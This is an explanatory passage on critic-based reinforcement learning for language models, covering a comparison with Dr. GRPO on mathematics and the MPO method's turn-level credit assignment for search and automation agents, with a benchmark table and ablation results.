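In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) compared a critic-based method using one response per prompt with Dr. GRPO using groups of 16, keeping the total number of responses equal. The critic-based method matched or beat Dr. GRPO on mathematics with models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Two of their changes address problems that arise when rewards hardly vary. They restrict the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards, which rules out extreme errors, and they don't divide advantages by the batch's standard deviation. In a test on 1,460 problems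 that the model could already solve, true advantages shrank as the policy improved, and the division kept enlarging what remained. Removing the division left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025.

#### Credit for each turn

An agent's response consists of many turns, such as search queries and commands. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic's predictions changed mostly from one turn to the next. In a typical search session, differences between turns accounted for about 90% of the variance in the predictions. The paper's method, MPO, uses the critic to compute an advantage for each turn, then adjusts the advantages of individual tokens without changing the turn's average.

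The table gives single-attempt success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first three tests require searching for information.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3% | 33.9% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% | 11.7% |
| VAPO | 43.2% | 33.9% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| SAO | 43.8% | 35.6% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% | 13.3% |

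Ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO on GAIA and HLE, so using a critic was not enough to guarantee a better result. With a 30-billion-parameter model, VAPO, SAO and MPO all beat GRPO on all four tests. The relative gap was largest on Automation Bench, where the untrained models almost never succeeded. Part of that gap may come from groups in which every attempt failed, because they give GRPO no signal, while a critic can still distinguish better steps from worse ones.

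Part of MPO's lead comes from a change to how it weights updates rather than from its critic. Without that change, it scored 45.7% on BrowseComp-Plus. When Ren and colleagues instead gave every token in a turn the same advantage, it scored 41.8%, which is 6 points below the full version of MPO and about the same as PPO. They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the 6-point drop suggests that the critic's token-level predictions contained useful information.
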